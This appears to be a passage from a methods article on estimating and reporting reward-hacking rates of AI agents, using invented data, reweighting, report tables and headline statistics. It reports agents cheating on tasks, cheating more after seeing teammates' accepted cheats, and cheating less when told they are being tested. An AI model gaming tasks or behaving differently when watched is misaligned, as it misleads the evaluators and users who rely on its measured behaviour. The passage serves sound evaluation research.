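Suppose, as in the discussion of meta-regression, that tasks A, B and C in the invented data are easy and D, E and F are hard. The average rate is 1.7% on the easy tasks and 56.7% on the hard ones. If easy tasks make up 90% of expected use, the reweighted rate is

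0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 56.7% = 7.2%

with a standard error of 3.0 points. The unweighted rate was 29.2%. If the share of hard tasks were 20% instead of 10%, the reweighted rate would be 12.7% (own calculations). An evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each group, so that readers with a different mix of tasks can apply their own weights.

The suite doesn't need the same mix of tasks as everyday use. For a given number of tasks, the reweighted rate is most precise when each group's share of the suite is proportional to *q* times the standard deviation of its task rates. In this example, about 63% of the tasks should be hard, even though hard tasks make up only 10% of use (own calculation). Each standard deviation comes from only three tasks, so the exact share is unreliable, but a group with highly variable rates should still get more tasks than its share of use suggests.

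### Kinds of task missing from the suite

Reweighting can't correct for a kind of task that the suite leaves out, because there is no measured rate to multiply by the weight. The evaluator can only calculate upper and lower limits on the overall hack rate. If the easy and hard tasks above cover 95% of expected use, the overall rate is between 6.8%, if the model never hacks on the missing 5%, and 11.8%, if it always does (own calculation).

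A suite of single-agent tasks leaves out teamwork. Vaid found that agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. If the missing 5% consisted of such cases, the overall rate would be 11.5%, close to the upper limit (own calculation). Among agents given a new problem and an empty team record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. Evaluations in which every agent starts fresh can't measure this effect of an agent's history.

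Collections of user complaints can help evaluators find kinds of task missing from their evaluation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reported incidents of agents misbehaving, and a language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody knows how many sessions produced these reports, so evaluators can't use the reports to estimate a hack rate or set a weight.

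Models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. peralice added a line to one environment's prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line, so its rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

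Adding more test tasks would not correct this bias. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. Evaluators could run a sample of tasks with and without a line like peralice's and publish the paired difference. A large difference would mean that the suite's hack rate may not apply to real use.

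### A report for the invented data

A report should begin with the definition of a hack, the exact prompt, the agent software and the rules for excluding runs. The results can then fit in a table. The entries below bring together calculations from earlier sections, and all intervals are 95% intervals:

| Item | Invented data |
|---|---|
| Hacked runs per task | A 0/20, B 0/20, C 1/20, D 2/20, E 12/20, F 20/20 |
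| Run-weighted average | 29.2% |
| Task-weighted average | 29.2%, with a standard error of 17.0 points for similar tasks and 2.3 points for these six |
| Between-task standard deviation (*τ*) | 4.5 from the binomial mixed model; 2.0 from the two-stage method (interval 1.2 to 7.0) |
| Prediction interval for a new task | 0.1% to 99% (two-stage method) |
| Highest task rates | F 100% (84% to 100%), E 60% (39% to 78%) |
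| Paired difference from model Y | 8.3 points higher (−3 to 20 for similar tasks, 2 to 15 for these six) |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Unknown, because there are no human labels |
| Tasks with a known exploit | D, E and F; probably C; A and B unknown |
| Rate reweighted to use | 7.2% with 10% hard tasks, 12.7% with 20% |

(Intervals for the highest task rates are Wilson intervals, own calculation.)

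The judge's unknown error rate limits what we can conclude from several other rows. For example, Task C's only hack could be a false alarm, in which case the task might have no exploit.

The counts are the most important row, because readers can use them to recalculate both averages, *τ*, and the prediction interval with the methods they prefer. For a large suite, a data file with one row per run is more practical than a table. Each row needs the task, model, prompt and label.

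An evaluator can publish a file of per-task results without revealing the tasks. Zhou and colleagues released every pass-or-fail result with the problem's identifier, but not the programs the models wrote. For a private suite, the identifiers could be arbitrary codes. Tasks that share an environment should carry a common code so readers can account for the grouping.

If the evaluation also measures capability, the report should give the success rate with and without hacked runs. In Kouremetis's study, the average success rate without an anti-cheating instruction was 41.5%, but 26.1% when cheated successes did not count. NIST notes that exploitable tasks can make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely, because those models don't get the extra successes that come from exploiting the tasks.

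### What evaluators publish now

Recent publications differ in how finely they break down their results. Roth and colleagues released traces from their command-line benchmark, so anyone can count the hacks on each task. The data that Gray Swan publishes by model and environment do not show differences between scenarios that share an environment.

Developers' system cards can break down hack rates by evaluation and prompt. *Reward Hacking*, the digest of Anthropic's findings, gives these rates for tasks with no honest solution:

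| Evaluation | Model | No anti-hacking prompt | Anti-hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Even this limited breakdown is useful because it shows that, for Opus 4.6, the prompt was associated with less hacking in coding but more in computer use. If Anthropic had averaged the two evaluations equally, the rate would have been about 34.5% with or without the prompt (own calculation), and the prompt would have appeared to have no effect. Effects can also cancel out among the tasks within each evaluation, and only results by task would reveal this.

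### When a decision needs one number

There are good reasons to report a headline number, provided that the evaluator chooses the statistic before seeing the results and matches it to the decision. A buyer comparing 20 models can't study a table of task rates for each one, and a regulator may need a threshold that companies know in advance. A long table also lets a developer advertise whichever row looks best.

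The three invented models from the previous comparison show how much the choice matters. Model X is the original, model Y hacks somewhat less on the same tasks, and model Z hacks easy task A often and hard task F less (own calculations):

| Summary | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hack rate | 29.2% | 20.8% | 29.2% | Whether a new version hacks more on a fixed suite |
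| Tasks with any hack | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Which scorers need repair |
| Highest task rate | 100% | 90% | 60% | Which tasks need a restriction or human review |
| Expected hacks in 10,000 runs, 90% of them easy | 720 | 420 | 2,300 | Which model to buy and how much review to plan for |

Model Z has the lowest maximum hacking rate but would produce the most hacks in use, because it often hacks one of the easy tasks that make up most of the buyer's work. Model X has the same average rate as Z but would produce less than a third as many hacks.

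The share of tasks with at least one hack depends heavily on the number of runs per task. If model X's observed rates were its true rates, the expected share would be 29% with one run per task, 44% with five and 59% with 20 (own calculation). The number of runs also affects claims about whole models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in the AISI tests had cheated. The Cloud Security Alliance gives 475 runs per model for those tests. If the runs were independent, even a model with a hack rate of 1% would have a 99% chance of being caught at least once (own calculation). Knowing that a model has cheated therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between models.

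The highest rate observed on any task tends to rise with the number of tasks tested. If a model had a true rate of 5% on every task, the chance of observing a rate of 20% or more on at least one task, with 20 runs per task, would be 9% with six tasks and 80% with 100 (own calculation). A regulator who limited the highest observed rate would therefore penalize companies for testing more tasks. To avoid this, the regulator would have to fix the number of tasks and runs, and require new runs of the tasks with the highest rates to remove the effect of luck.

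The expected number of hacks is usually the best summary for a buyer because it combines the hack rates with the planned work, but it is also the hardest to estimate. With the standard error of 3.0 points from the reweighting example, a rough 95% interval for model X is about 130 to 1,300 hacks in 10,000 runs (own calculation), even if the 90% share of easy tasks is exactly right. The buyer can improve the estimate by checking a random sample of the agent's real work after deployment and replacing the suite's rates with the observed ones.
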